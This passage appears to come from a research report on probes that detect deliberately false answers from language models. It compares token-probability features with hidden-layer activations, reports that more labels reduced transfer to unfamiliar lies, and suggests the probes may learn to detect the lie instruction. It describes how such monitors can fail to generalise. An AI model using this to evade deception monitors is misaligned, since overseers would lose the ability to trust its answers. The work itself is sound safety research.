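For deliberately wrong answers, AUROC was highest when the probe read only the text and the token probabilities, and it fell modestly when the auditor added hidden layers. The drop occurred with 560 labels, but a shortage of labels doesn't seem to be the cause. If the probe were fitting random noise in a small sample, more labels of the same kind should have helped. Instead, with all six layers, the average AUROC on unfamiliar lies fell from 0.701 with 300 labels to 0.668 with 3,000.

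Going from 100 to 3,000 labels lowered performance for seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and raised it for the other four. Still, the pattern fits a probe that learns more and more about one kind of lie. The activations came from conversations that included the instruction to lie or tell the truth, so a probe could have learned to detect the instruction. In line with this, the performance of Llama's probe fell the least on lies about the model's own character, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie.

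The eight token-probability statistics may have transferred better because there were so few of them, or because they measure something a hidden layer doesn't, the probability the model assigned to its own reply. To separate the two explanations, Goyal and colleagues would have to repeat the test on unfamiliar lies with the same layer compressed to different numbers of directions.
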